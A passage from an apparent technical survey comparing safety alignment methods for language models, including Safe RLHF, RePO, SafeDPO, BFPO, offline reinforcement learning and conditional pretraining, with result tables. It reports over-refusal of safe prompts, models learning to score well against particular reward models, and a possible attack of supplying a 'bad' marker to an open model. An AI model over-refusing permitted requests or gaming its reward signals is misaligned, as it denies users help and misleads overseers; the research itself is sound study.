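In a more direct test, annotators gave a single overall preference for each pair of responses from the first round. Ordinary RLHF on those preferences made the model more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Annotators also agreed with each other less often on the overall preference (61.7%) than on separate judgements of helpfulness (69.0%) or safety (66.5%).

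### When very safe answers hide unsafe ones

When only the average cost is constrained, a safe answer can offset an unsafe one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. Suppose a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though the second answer is unsafe. Safe RLHF would then lower λ and concentrate on helpfulness.

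Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only the positive costs:

maximise E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − λ · E[max(C(x, y), 0)]

In the example, the very safe answer adds 0 to the penalty and the unsafe one adds 5, so the safe answer can't cancel the unsafe one. Training optimizes only helpfulness and closeness to the reference policy when a response is safe, but balances reward against cost, as Safe RLHF does, when it is unsafe. The weight λ grows whenever a batch contains an unsafe response and never falls.

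Peng and colleagues prove that this objective is equivalent to requiring every response to be safe, provided λ can grow without limit. In practice they cap λ to keep training under control, so the objective penalizes unsafe responses strongly but doesn't guarantee that every response is safe.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies DPO to helpfulness and safety one after the other. The cost model and GPT-4 scored responses to different sets of prompts, so their percentages aren't directly comparable:

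| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.2 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.7 | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.2 | −8.3 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | +1.0 | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.5 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.2 | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
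| SACPO | +2.9 | 4.1 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | +0.2 | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is a clear case of safety compensation. Its average cost was far below zero, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model.

The cost-model scores are probably biased towards RePO, because the same cost model supplied its training signal. GPT-4's judgements are better evidence, especially for Llama3.2-3B, where Peng and colleagues trained all three versions themselves, whereas for Alpaca-7B they used publicly released versions of the rival models. On Llama, RePO beat Safe RLHF by 23 percentage points in GPT-4's judgements, but GPT-4 still rated nearly a third of RePO's responses unsafe.

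### SafeDPO and the hard constraint

RePO still needs a cost model and reinforcement learning, but *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses neither. It needs only a helpfulness preference for each pair of responses and a safety label for each response, so "chosen" means "more helpful", whether or not the response is safe.

They start from the strict requirement that Dai and colleagues relaxed, under which the policy must never give an unsafe response. To build it into the reward, they define

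r_c(x, y) = r(x, y) if y is safe, and −∞ if y is unsafe

Putting r_c into the standard formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_c(x, y)/β) / Z_c(x)

Because exp(−∞) is zero, unsafe responses get zero probability. The safe ones divide up the probability according to the reference policy and their rewards.

Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives a useful safe answer 30% of the time, a refusal 50% and a harmful answer 20%, with helpfulness rewards of 1, 0 and 2 respectively. Without the constraint, the harmful answer's share rises to 53%. With the constraint, it falls to zero, while the useful safe answer's share rises to 62% and the refusal's falls to 38%.

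A finite penalty K for unsafe responses gets almost the same result, as long as the reference policy gives safe responses a combined probability of at least δ on every prompt. To keep the probability of an unsafe response at or below u, it is enough that

K ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β log((1 − δ)/δ) + β log((1 − u)/u)

With rewards that span 10 points, β = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and u = 0.001, a penalty of 11.15 is enough. Kim and colleagues consider the condition on δ mild, because a model can always refuse.

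Nobody can observe r_c directly. DPO needs only comparisons, though, and the safety labels determine how r_c would change them:

- If both responses are safe, r_c equals r, so the recorded helpfulness preference stands.
- If only one is safe, the reward gap is infinite, and the Bradley–Terry model prefers the safe response with probability 1.
- If both are unsafe, the optimal policy would never produce either, so the pair drops out.

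SafeDPO therefore reverses a pair if the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, discards it if both are unsafe, and otherwise leaves it alone. Kim and colleagues prove that the DPO loss on the transformed data equals the loss on comparisons generated by r_c. (The summary of SafeDPO in *BSO*, mentioned earlier, keeps pairs of unsafe responses. The published method drops them.)

The final loss adds a safety margin, Δ, to pairs with one safe and one unsafe response:

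L_SafeDPO = −E[log σ(m − (h⁻ − h⁺)Δ)]

Here m is the usual DPO margin after any reversal, and h is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. In ordinary DPO, a pair loses weight as the model learns it, but with Δ = 10, the value used in the main experiments, a safe–unsafe pair keeps a weight close to 1 until m approaches 10.

Kim and colleagues also prove that Δ doesn't change the optimal policy, which already gives unsafe responses zero probability. Training never quite reaches that optimum, so Δ still matters. Values up to 10 worked well, while Δ = 50 made the model less helpful.

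The data may not be enough to reach the ideal policy that the theory describes. If every response recorded for a prompt is unsafe, SafeDPO discards all of that prompt's pairs and learns nothing from them about how to answer it. SafeDPO would discard 82% of PKU-SafeRLHF if it used the safety judgements from Kumar and colleagues' audit.

### What one wrong safety label does

Because the safety labels decide whether SafeDPO keeps, reverses or drops a pair, a single wrong label can change the lesson completely. The rows below give the true status of each response:

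| Chosen / rejected | Correct treatment | Chosen response mislabelled | Rejected response mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / safe | Keep | Reverse and add Δ: favours the less helpful answer | Keep and add Δ: pushes too hard against a safe answer |
| Safe / unsafe | Keep and add Δ | Drop: loses a good safety example | Keep without Δ: right direction, weaker push |
| Unsafe / safe | Reverse and add Δ | Keep without Δ: favours the unsafe answer | Drop: loses a good safety example |
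| Unsafe / unsafe | Drop | Keep and add Δ: favours the more helpful unsafe answer | Reverse and add Δ: favours the less helpful unsafe answer |

The model learns to favour an unsafe answer only when a labeller has marked an unsafe response "safe". The damage is worst in the bottom row. For example, both responses in the earlier pair recommend phishing to steal classified information. If the labeller misses the harm in one of them, SafeDPO treats that response as the safe alternative and trains the model towards it with the full Δ applied. Mislabelling a safe response as unsafe reduces helpfulness or loses data.

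### SafeDPO against its rivals

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO and several rivals on a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, starting from Alpaca-7B. For SACPO they used the released model. On the helpfulness scale below, 0 is the model before preference training and 10 is DPO trained on helpfulness preferences. The last two columns are from XSTest, the set of unsafe prompts and similar-looking safe ones, with GPT-5.1 as the judge:

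| Method | Helpfulness | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Safe prompts refused | Safe replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness preferences | 10.0 | 37.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness preferences | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| DPO, only pairs with a safe chosen response | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 3.2% | 84.5% |
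| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% | 12.4% | 100% |

Dropping the pairs with an unsafe chosen response did surprisingly little to make the model's responses safe. Even with Δ = 10 added, the cost model rated only 62% of responses safe after filtering, compared with 97% for SafeDPO. With Δ added, the two methods differ only in the pairs that SafeDPO reverses, so most of its advantage over filtering must come from those pairs.

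Yeh and Li found that reversing labels on PKU-SafeRLHF worked badly, but they used reward models' votes to choose which pairs to reverse, and this method can reverse pairs with two harmful responses. SafeDPO reverses a pair only when one response is labeled safe. The size of the effect is still hard to reconcile with Kumar and colleagues' audit, in which only 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs had an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one. The dataset's own labels probably put many more pairs in that group.

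On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers to the 200 unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. But SafeDPO also fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Each method is reported at only one setting, so it's unclear whether SafeDPO separates the two kinds of prompt better or just refuses more readily.

Human raters saw almost no difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. Five annotators judged two responses per prompt from each model, across 100 prompts. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. Before preference training, only 43% of the model's responses were rated safe but 86.8% were rated helpful, because annotators were told to count a harmful answer as helpful if it did what the user asked.

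GPT-4 didn't separate the criteria this way. It gave a detailed list of scams 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness and a polite refusal 8 to 10. A judge like that merges safety and helpfulness again, so its helpfulness scores are a poor measure of how much helpfulness a model lost in becoming safer.

SafeDPO's clearest advantage is that it takes less time and compute to train. Training took 23 minutes, compared with almost 10 hours for Safe RLHF, which has to generate new responses throughout training and keep six networks in use. SafeDPO uses only two, the policy and the reference policy.

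Neither Kim and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues compared SafeDPO with RePO directly, but both scored Alpaca-7B models on PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts with the same older version of the cost model. RePO's responses were 96.1% safe and SafeDPO's were 96%. Safe RLHF scored about 91% in both papers, which suggests that the tests were similar. The near-tie probably favours SafeDPO, because only RePO's training used this cost model.

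The helpfulness scores are less consistent. Safe RLHF scored below its starting model in Peng and colleagues' test and far above it in Kim and colleagues', even though both tests used the same reward model. Peng and colleagues used the released Safe RLHF model, while Kim and colleagues trained their own, which may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues' model also lost most of its lead when they scored it with a newer reward model and cost model, which suggests it had learned to score well with the older ones in particular.

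### Ranking pairs by both criteria

Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO; Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also trains directly on labelled pairs, but gives each combination of safety labels its own target. It ranks a helpful safe response highest, followed by an unhelpful safe one and an unhelpful harmful one. A helpful harmful response comes last, because more detail makes it more dangerous.

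Let y⁺ again be the more helpful response, and let S be 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The target for a pair is

g = (3/2)S⁺ − (1/2)S⁻ − α

With α = 0.5, the four combinations get these targets:

| More helpful / less helpful | Target g | Response favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Safe / unsafe | 1 | More helpful |
| Safe / safe | 0.5 | More helpful |
| Unsafe / unsafe | −0.5 | Less helpful |
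| Unsafe / safe | −1 | Less helpful |

The loss is the squared distance between the target and the policy's current preference:

L_BFPO = E[(log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) − g/τ)²]

The constant τ has the same role as β in DPO. DPO keeps widening the gap between two responses, whereas BFPO stops at a fixed gap. This limits how far a wrong safety label can move the model, but the label can still move it in the wrong direction. For example, if the more helpful response is unsafe, the other is safe, and the labeller misses the harm, the target changes from −1 to 0.5.

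BFPO also keeps pairs of harmful responses, which SafeDPO drops, although they contain no safe answer for the model to learn.

Zhang and colleagues tested BFPO by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral on 30,000 general helpfulness pairs and 30,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They also tried a naive mixture of the two datasets, which treated the more helpful response as the winner in the general data and the safer one as the winner in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and the share of harmless responses to prompts meant to draw out harmful ones:

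| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0 | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3 | 96.9% |
| DPO, naive mixture | 14.7 | 39.7% |
| IPO, naive mixture | 13.2 | 89.8% |
| BFPO | 13.3 | 95.2% |
| BFPO with α = 0 | 12.8 | 92.9% |
| BFPO with α = 0 and no balanced sampling | 15.6 | 88.8% |

With DPO, the naive mixture produced the least safe model, even though half of its data came from a safety dataset. Zhang and colleagues think the model learned mostly from the helpfulness data. That doesn't explain why it did worse than the model trained only on helpfulness data. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, since the helpfulness-only model was Zephyr, an existing public model.

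Mixing alone can't be the whole problem either, because IPO, a relative of DPO that also aims for a fixed gap, reached 89.8% on the same mixture. BFPO did better, but the last row of the table suggests that its extra safety depended on α and on drawing equal numbers of examples from the two datasets. Without them, it was slightly less safe than IPO but more helpful.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr on responses to 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from it. BFPO raised the share of harmless responses from 62.9% to 88.8%, and DPO raised it to 74.4%. No human labelled this data. The classifier that supplied the safety labels also scored the results, so the test would miss any kind of harm the classifier doesn't recognise.

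These figures can't be compared with those for SafeDPO or RePO, because the starting models, prompts and judges were all different. Zhang and colleagues did run Dai and colleagues' final model on their own benchmark, where it scored 71.8% for overall safety and 1.0 for helpfulness, while BFPO scored 77.2% and 13.3. But Dai and colleagues' model was built on the older LLaMA-7B, which may account for much of the difference.

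### One judge for harmful and harmless requests

Developers can also make the correct behaviour depend on the request, so that one judge covers both safety and helpfulness. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. For harmless requests, the judge passes answers and fails refusals or "pivots" to something else, and for harmful requests it does the reverse.

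The judge receives the context it needs to recognise the harm, such as the earlier conversation in a multi-turn task or the request behind a disguised attack. When the model uses tools, this context also includes which action would be unsafe.

Reflection first trained a separate "teacher" model for safety and alignment. The teacher's supervised training included both harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful. Safety tasks then made up 5% of its reinforcement learning data, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. Reflection then trained Beam to combine the behaviour of this teacher with that of another trained for general capabilities. This step is known as distillation.

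A model that refused everything would pass five sixths of the safety tasks in a 1:5 mix, while one that answered everything would pass one sixth. This may help explain why, in relative terms, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% during reinforcement learning and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered refusals by 4.4% and raised compliance by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the two stages together raised refusals of harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by about 1.6%. Reflection doesn't report results for other mixes, so the effect of the 1:5 ratio is uncertain.

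The released model refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection measured these rates on its own benchmark, which uses a scoring rule similar to the one in training, so they aren't comparable with the XSTest results for SafeDPO.

The teacher's size also mattered. In earlier tests with the same data and training recipe, replacing a 100-billion-parameter teacher with a 501-billion-parameter one cut over-refusal by a relative 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

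## Offline reinforcement learning on harmful and helpful examples together

Once every response has its own safety label, developers can keep harmful responses in training as examples of what to avoid. SafeDPO does this only when a harmful response is paired with a safe one. Offline reinforcement learning gives each response a numerical reward, so it can also learn from unpaired responses and treat severe harm differently from mild harm.

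Harmful examples also help a model recognise harm. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued training OLMo 1B, a small open model, on Reddit comments. The model got better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones when the toxic sentences were added, but not when only the non-toxic sentences were.

Harmful responses should never be targets for imitation, because the model could learn to copy them. *Two to Tango* (2026) therefore limits their use to training a detector, pushing the model away from such responses, and testing the model.

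### Weighting examples by advantage

Plain imitation minimises −log π_θ(y|x) on every recorded response, including harmful ones. Imitating only the safe responses leaves the harmful ones out of the loss, so the model learns nothing from them. Reward-weighted regression keeps every response but multiplies its loss by exp(r/β), so responses with higher rewards count for more.

A refinement compares each reward with what the prompt usually yields. The value V(x) is the average reward that a given policy earns on prompt x, and the advantage of a response is the amount by which it beats that average:

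A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x)

Advantage-weighted regression minimises −E[exp(A(x, y)/β) · log π_θ(y|x)]. Suppose a dataset contains three kinds of response to a risky prompt, with the shares and rewards below. The value is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.3. The last two columns show what a model that fits the weighted data perfectly would produce:

| Response | Share of data | Reward | Advantage | Result, β = 1 | Result, β = 0.5 |
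|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 50% | −1 | −0.7 | 18% | 4% |
| Refusal | 30% | 0 | 0.3 | 29% | 16% |
| Useful safe answer | 20% | 1 | 1.3 | 53% | 80% |

The formula for the optimal policy gives these shares when the behaviour policy is the reference policy. Imitating only the safe responses would give 60% refusals and 40% useful answers, because it copies the proportions in the data. Weighting shifts the model towards useful answers but leaves some probability on the harmful one.

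Subtracting the value multiplies all of a prompt's weights by the same factor, so it changes how much the prompt counts in training but not each response's share of the prompt's weight. If a second prompt's recorded responses all earn a reward of 1 and β = 0.5, reward weighting gives its examples an average weight of 7.4, compared with 1.8 for the risky prompt. Advantage weighting gives the second prompt an average of 1.0 and the risky prompt 3.4, so training concentrates on the prompt where the choice of response affects the reward.

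However, every exponential weight is positive, so a harmful answer loses probability only when better answers to the same prompt gain more. If all the recorded answers are equally harmful and V equals their average reward, each has an advantage of zero and a weight of one, and the model learns to imitate them as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This is a serious weakness for datasets like PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses in a pair are often harmful.

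### Discarding responses with negative advantage

Advantage-Leftover-Lunch (A-LoL), which Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Leftover Lunch*, discards responses with a negative advantage instead of giving them a small weight. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a reference policy to imitate the dataset.
2. Generate answers to held-out prompts with that policy and score them with a reward model.
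3. Train a small network on top of the frozen reference policy to predict the score from the prompt alone. Its prediction is V(x).
4. Subtract V(x) from the reward of each recorded response, and discard the response if the result is negative.
5. Train on the remaining responses, using the gradient −A · w · ∇log π_θ(y|x).

Here w is the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which adjusts for the difference between the policy being trained and the reference policy. Baheti and colleagues kept w between 0.1 and 1.9 because training collapsed without a limit.

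They also sampled responses in proportion to their advantage, so the advantage counts twice. In the three-response example, A-LoL would drop the harmful answer. If we ignore w, the useful answer would get about 93% of the remaining weight and the refusal about 7%.

Baheti and colleagues applied the method to HH-RLHF with LLaMA-7B. They trained the value network on one answer to each of 280 prompts, then used it to compute advantages for 143,000 training examples. About 46,000 of the advantages, roughly a third, were negative.

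All 143,000 were responses that annotators had preferred. Baheti and colleagues read the 50 with the lowest advantage and found that 26 were unsafe, either offensive or giving malicious advice. Two more expressed inappropriate opinions, and the other 22 were poor quality. These results fit the finding by Chehbouni and colleagues that annotators often chose a harmful response because the alternative was worse. They don't give an error rate for the whole dataset, since Baheti and colleagues deliberately read the worst cases.

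A-LoL doesn't learn from harmful examples in this experiment, though. It never uses the rejected responses, and it discards the worst of the preferred ones. In practice, it filters the preferred responses with a threshold that varies by prompt, then trains on the rest with a weighted loss.

A separate reward model scored the trained models on the test prompts. The comparison included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online reinforcement learning method that generates new responses during training:

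| Method | Reward, harmlessness prompts | Reward, all prompts | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred responses | 60.7 | 51.9 | 43 |
| DPO | 60.9 | 58.6 | 67 |
| PPO | 64.0 | 48.0 | 17 |
| Reward weighting, none discarded | 63.7 | 55.1 | 39 |
| A-LoL | 64.3 | 57.3 | 42 |
| A-LoL, ratio w computed per token | 64.4 | 57.6 | 40 |

A-LoL did better than DPO on harmlessness prompts but slightly worse overall. PPO nearly matched A-LoL on harmlessness but gave very short answers that scored poorly on requests for help. Reward weighting alone produced most of A-LoL's improvement in harmlessness over imitation. Using advantages and discarding a third of the data added only 0.6 points on harmlessness prompts, compared with 2.2 points across all prompts.

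Human judgements of safety were less clear. Annotators compared each model's answers with the preferred responses in the test set. DPO won 54% of 43 safety comparisons, A-LoL won 47% of 45, and the per-token version won 63% of 49. With so few prompts, each figure could be off by about 14 percentage points, so these results don't establish that any of the three is safer than the others. Baheti and colleagues left PPO out of this evaluation.

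A second experiment gives better evidence that the method can extract useful examples from poor data. Baheti and colleagues trained DialoGPT, a 355-million-parameter model, on 87,000 downvoted Reddit replies. The reward combined safety with fluency, engagement and other qualities. A-LoL estimated a negative advantage for 48% of the replies. The per-token version raised the average safety score from 0.81 to 0.89, about the same as the 0.88 it reached when trained on popular replies. The same classifiers supplied the reward and the test scores, so the model may have learned to score well on them better than it learned to be safe.

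### Steering the model one token at a time

Unlike A-LoL, which treats a response as a single choice, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) estimates how each new token affects future reward. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*.

Let h be the text so far and a the next token. ILQL learns two quantities: Q(h, a), the reward to expect after adding a, and V(h), the reward to expect before choosing a token. It trains Q to match the immediate reward plus the value of the text that results. It trains V with the loss

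|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(h, a) − V(h)

The term 1(u < 0) is one when Q is below V and zero otherwise. With τ = 0.5, V is the average Q in the data. A higher τ penalises underestimates more, which moves V towards the Q of the best choice in the data. If Q takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with the frequencies of the earlier example, V is −0.3 at τ = 0.5 and 0.5 at τ = 0.9.

This matters when a good response starts like a bad one. Snell and colleagues give the example of film reviews that begin "The movie wasn't". Most of these are negative, but the most positive reviews in their example also start that way. A method that estimates the average outcome would avoid this opening. ILQL estimates the value of good continuations, so it can choose the opening and then avoid the bad endings.

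ILQL doesn't train a new policy on these values. It fine-tunes a model to imitate all the data, which gives an estimate π_b of the behaviour policy, and adjusts that model's probabilities during generation:

π(a|h) ∝ π_b(a|h) · exp((Q(h, a) − V(h))/β)

With β = 1, a token with an advantage of −2 loses about 86% of its weight before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Harmful examples are therefore directly useful, because Q learns from them which tokens tend to lead to harm. An extra loss term lowers Q for tokens that rarely appear in the data, where its estimates would be unreliable.

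Snell and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 4 million Reddit comments. A toxicity filter gave each comment a reward of 0 if it was non-toxic, −5 if moderately toxic and −10 if toxic. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the comments produced an average reward of −3.51. Fine-tuning on only the non-toxic ones produced −0.74, which means that the filter flagged between 7% and 15% of that model's comments. ILQL, which learned from both toxic and non-toxic comments, scored 0.0, with essentially none of its comments flagged.

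The result supports keeping the toxic comments, but it doesn't show a benefit from ILQL's more elaborate value estimates, because a simpler method that estimated average outcomes also scored 0.0. The same filter supplied both the reward and the test, so a perfect score doesn't rule out toxicity that the filter misses.

Offline reinforcement learning on a mixed dataset will maximise helpfulness or popularity at the expense of safety if the reward leaves safety out. When Snell and colleagues changed ILQL's reward to upvotes, it scored −5.00 on the toxicity test with no measurable variation, which suggests that nearly every comment was moderately toxic.

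ILQL adjusts probabilities during generation, so it has to run two models to produce each response. Snell and colleagues also used the same learned values to train a single policy by advantage weighting. In a game where the model asked questions about an image, the best score fell slightly, from −5.57 to −5.96. But the spread of scores across training settings rose from 0.46 to 2.82, so developers would need more trial and error to find settings that work.

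### Learning from single rated responses

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) turns the formula for the optimal policy into a regression problem. It needs only a prompt, one response and a rating, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) minimise

L_DRO = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))²]

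DRO trains the policy and the value function V together, as two separate networks. At the optimum, V equals β log Z(x), not the average reward. DRO has to estimate this term because it learns from single responses, whereas in DPO the term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared.

The squared error gives every response a target log ratio, including harmful ones. Suppose the reference policy reproduces the earlier mixture of 50% harmful answers, 30% refusals and 20% useful answers, and β = 1. Then V is about 0.03 and the harmful answer's target is −1.03, which cuts its probability from 50% to 18%. Advantage weighting has the same optimum, but DRO lowers the harmful answer's probability directly and stops at the target.

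DRO still needs examples of better responses. Richemond and colleagues prove that the loss has a unique solution if the dataset covers every response the reference policy could give. If the only recorded responses to a prompt are harmful ones with a reward of −1, the loss is also zero when V is −1 and the policy still matches the reference policy. The value network may avoid this solution by generalising from similar prompts with safe responses, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

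Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses single ratings but doesn't learn a separate value for each prompt. They trained T5 models on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of rated responses. A judge model preferred DRO's answers in 63.4% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion. The judge assessed helpfulness, not safety, and Richemond and colleagues call the study limited in tasks and scale.

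The experiments on ILQL, A-LoL and DRO date from 2022 to 2024 and used models with at most 7 billion parameters. They show that the methods can work, but give little evidence of how much the methods would improve a current model that already refuses most harmful requests.

A 2025 method tests DRO's regression on somewhat newer models. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), avoid the value network by changing the reward. They generate between 1 and 20 responses to each prompt with the reference policy, and replace the recorded response's reward with the share of these that score no higher. For continuous rewards this share is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, which gives Z an exact value:

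Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77, so a recorded response gains probability only if it beats at least 77% of the reference policy's responses. The target probability for a response that beats none of them is about 1/2,200 of its original probability.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method, using Llama 8B and Mistral 7B. QRPO generally matched or beat DPO on chat. On programming problems, its solutions passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO. Fine-tuning on only the correct solutions lowered the pass rate from 20.9% to 18.8%, which is further evidence that failed examples can be worth keeping. Matrenok and colleagues tested chat and code but did not compare QRPO with DRO, which has no open implementation.

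Replacing rewards with ranks could undo the safety benefit of absolute labels. If the reference policy nearly always answers a prompt harmfully, the least harmful of those answers gets a rank near 1, and training with β = 0.1 makes it up to ten times as likely.

### Filtering, markers and penalties compared

The most direct comparison of these approaches comes from pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line.

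Besides filtering and the two kinds of weighted regression, they tested two methods that keep undesirable text in view:

- Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, according to its score. The model learns to predict all the text, and developers start each generation with the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on good sentences, but for each token in a bad sentence it minimises −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The penalty is 2.3 at p = 0.9 and only 0.01 at p = 0.01, so it fades as the token becomes unlikely. Rafailov and colleagues included a version for preference pairs among their comparisons with DPO, which raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one.

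| Method | Undesirable output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Lowest or second lowest on every task | Largest loss of general ability on two of the three tasks |
| Conditional training | Lowest for toxicity and personal information, second lowest for code style | Small on language tasks, larger on code |
| Unlikelihood | Much lower for toxicity, slightly lower on the other tasks | Poor language-task accuracy when trained against toxicity |
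| Reward- and advantage-weighted regression | Slightly lower | Significant loss of general ability |

Conditional training offered the best balance, cutting the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. The weighted methods probably did badly because they still train the model to imitate undesirable text, only with less weight. A-LoL's better results are consistent with this explanation, since the method removes responses with a negative advantage. In a separate test, Baheti and colleagues found that removing these responses improved performance.

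Korbak and colleagues also ran ten rounds of automated attacks, in which another model searched for prompts that produced bad text. Unlikelihood was the most robust method against toxicity but the least robust against leaking personal information. Conditional training and filtering did well overall, but every model's score was still getting worse after ten rounds.

These results apply less directly to safety fine-tuning, which starts with a model that has already learned from undesirable text. When Korbak and colleagues used conditional training for only the last 10% of the data, the score for leaking personal information was 0.0023, compared with 0.0013 when they used it throughout. Fine-tuning normally uses far less than 10% of the training data.

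Wang and colleagues object that conditional training still teaches a model to write harmful text. Someone with access to an open-weight model could supply the "bad" marker to get it, and Korbak and colleagues didn't test that attack. In Wang and colleagues' own method, SLUNG, harmful tokens stay in the context, but the loss either excludes them (masking) or applies the unlikelihood penalty to them. The model learns to predict only the safe text that follows, which requires some understanding of the harmful text before it.

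One test of SLUNG added about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents containing toxic text to the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's training. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, both versions of SLUNG made the model better at recognising toxic comments, and the model generated much less toxicity. The benefit remained after instruction tuning.

The unlikelihood version was more sensitive to classifier mistakes, because a false positive trains the model to avoid good text, while masking only keeps the model from learning from it. Wang and colleagues had to limit the penalty to sentences with a toxicity score above 0.99. Even so, the unlikelihood version predicted harmless Reddit comments worse than the masked version, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1 (lower is better).

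### When a written warning fails

A simpler way to mark harmful material is to say in the text that it is false or forbidden. Research on "Negation Neglect", a term Mayne and colleagues introduced in 2026, suggests that this often fails. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) describes one of their main examples, in which they fine-tuned models on 10,000 synthetic documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The models came to believe the story even though each document had strong warnings before and after it that the story was untrue. According to Penman, Mayne and colleagues also found that models trained on misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopted it nearly as often as models trained on the same examples without labels.

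Penman ran a separate test with Qwen3-8B on four sets of invented claims. After training on documents with warnings, the model identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time, compared with an average of 15% without warnings. Most of that gap comes from one set with highly variable results, so the test doesn't show that warnings made the model worse at identifying the claims as fictional, but they clearly didn't help.

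Models easily follow such a warning when it appears in a prompt. Penman suggests that training may be different because the warning makes up only a small share of the tokens, so most of the loss comes from predicting the document. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked much better with a marker before each sentence or line than with one for the whole document, which fits this explanation.

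Penman's alternative, Goggles, changes the training updates instead of the text. A set of small networks learns to edit the gradients so that the trained model answers like a "teacher" copy that was told the documents are fictional. Developers can then use the same networks on new documents without the teacher. Preparing the networks took about 190 GPU-hours for one base model and one kind of framing. With Goggles, the model identified the invented claims as fictional 76% to 94% of the time, depending on the set. These scores measure beliefs about invented claims, so they don't establish that Goggles would stop a model from learning harmful instructions.

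The evidence is strongest against adding a label such as "the following answer is dangerous" and then training on the answer with the ordinary loss. The loss still rewards the model for predicting the harmful answer, and later users' questions won't include the warning.

Conditional training is the closest of the other methods, because it also puts a label in the text and trains on the harmful part. But it marks good text as well, repeats the marker throughout, and supplies the "good" marker during generation. Penman's test of written warnings doesn't cover this combination. Korbak and colleagues showed that conditional training can separate toxic from polite writing in a small model. A dangerous fact may be harder to separate than a style of writing, because a model that learned the fact after a "bad" marker might still use it after a "good" one.

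The test also doesn't cover methods that put the safety judgement into the loss. DRO and unlikelihood training can lower the probability of harmful responses, and A-LoL discards responses with a negative advantage, so none of them depends on the model responding to a warning. Reward weighting is more at risk because it still trains the model to imitate harmful responses, though with less weight.

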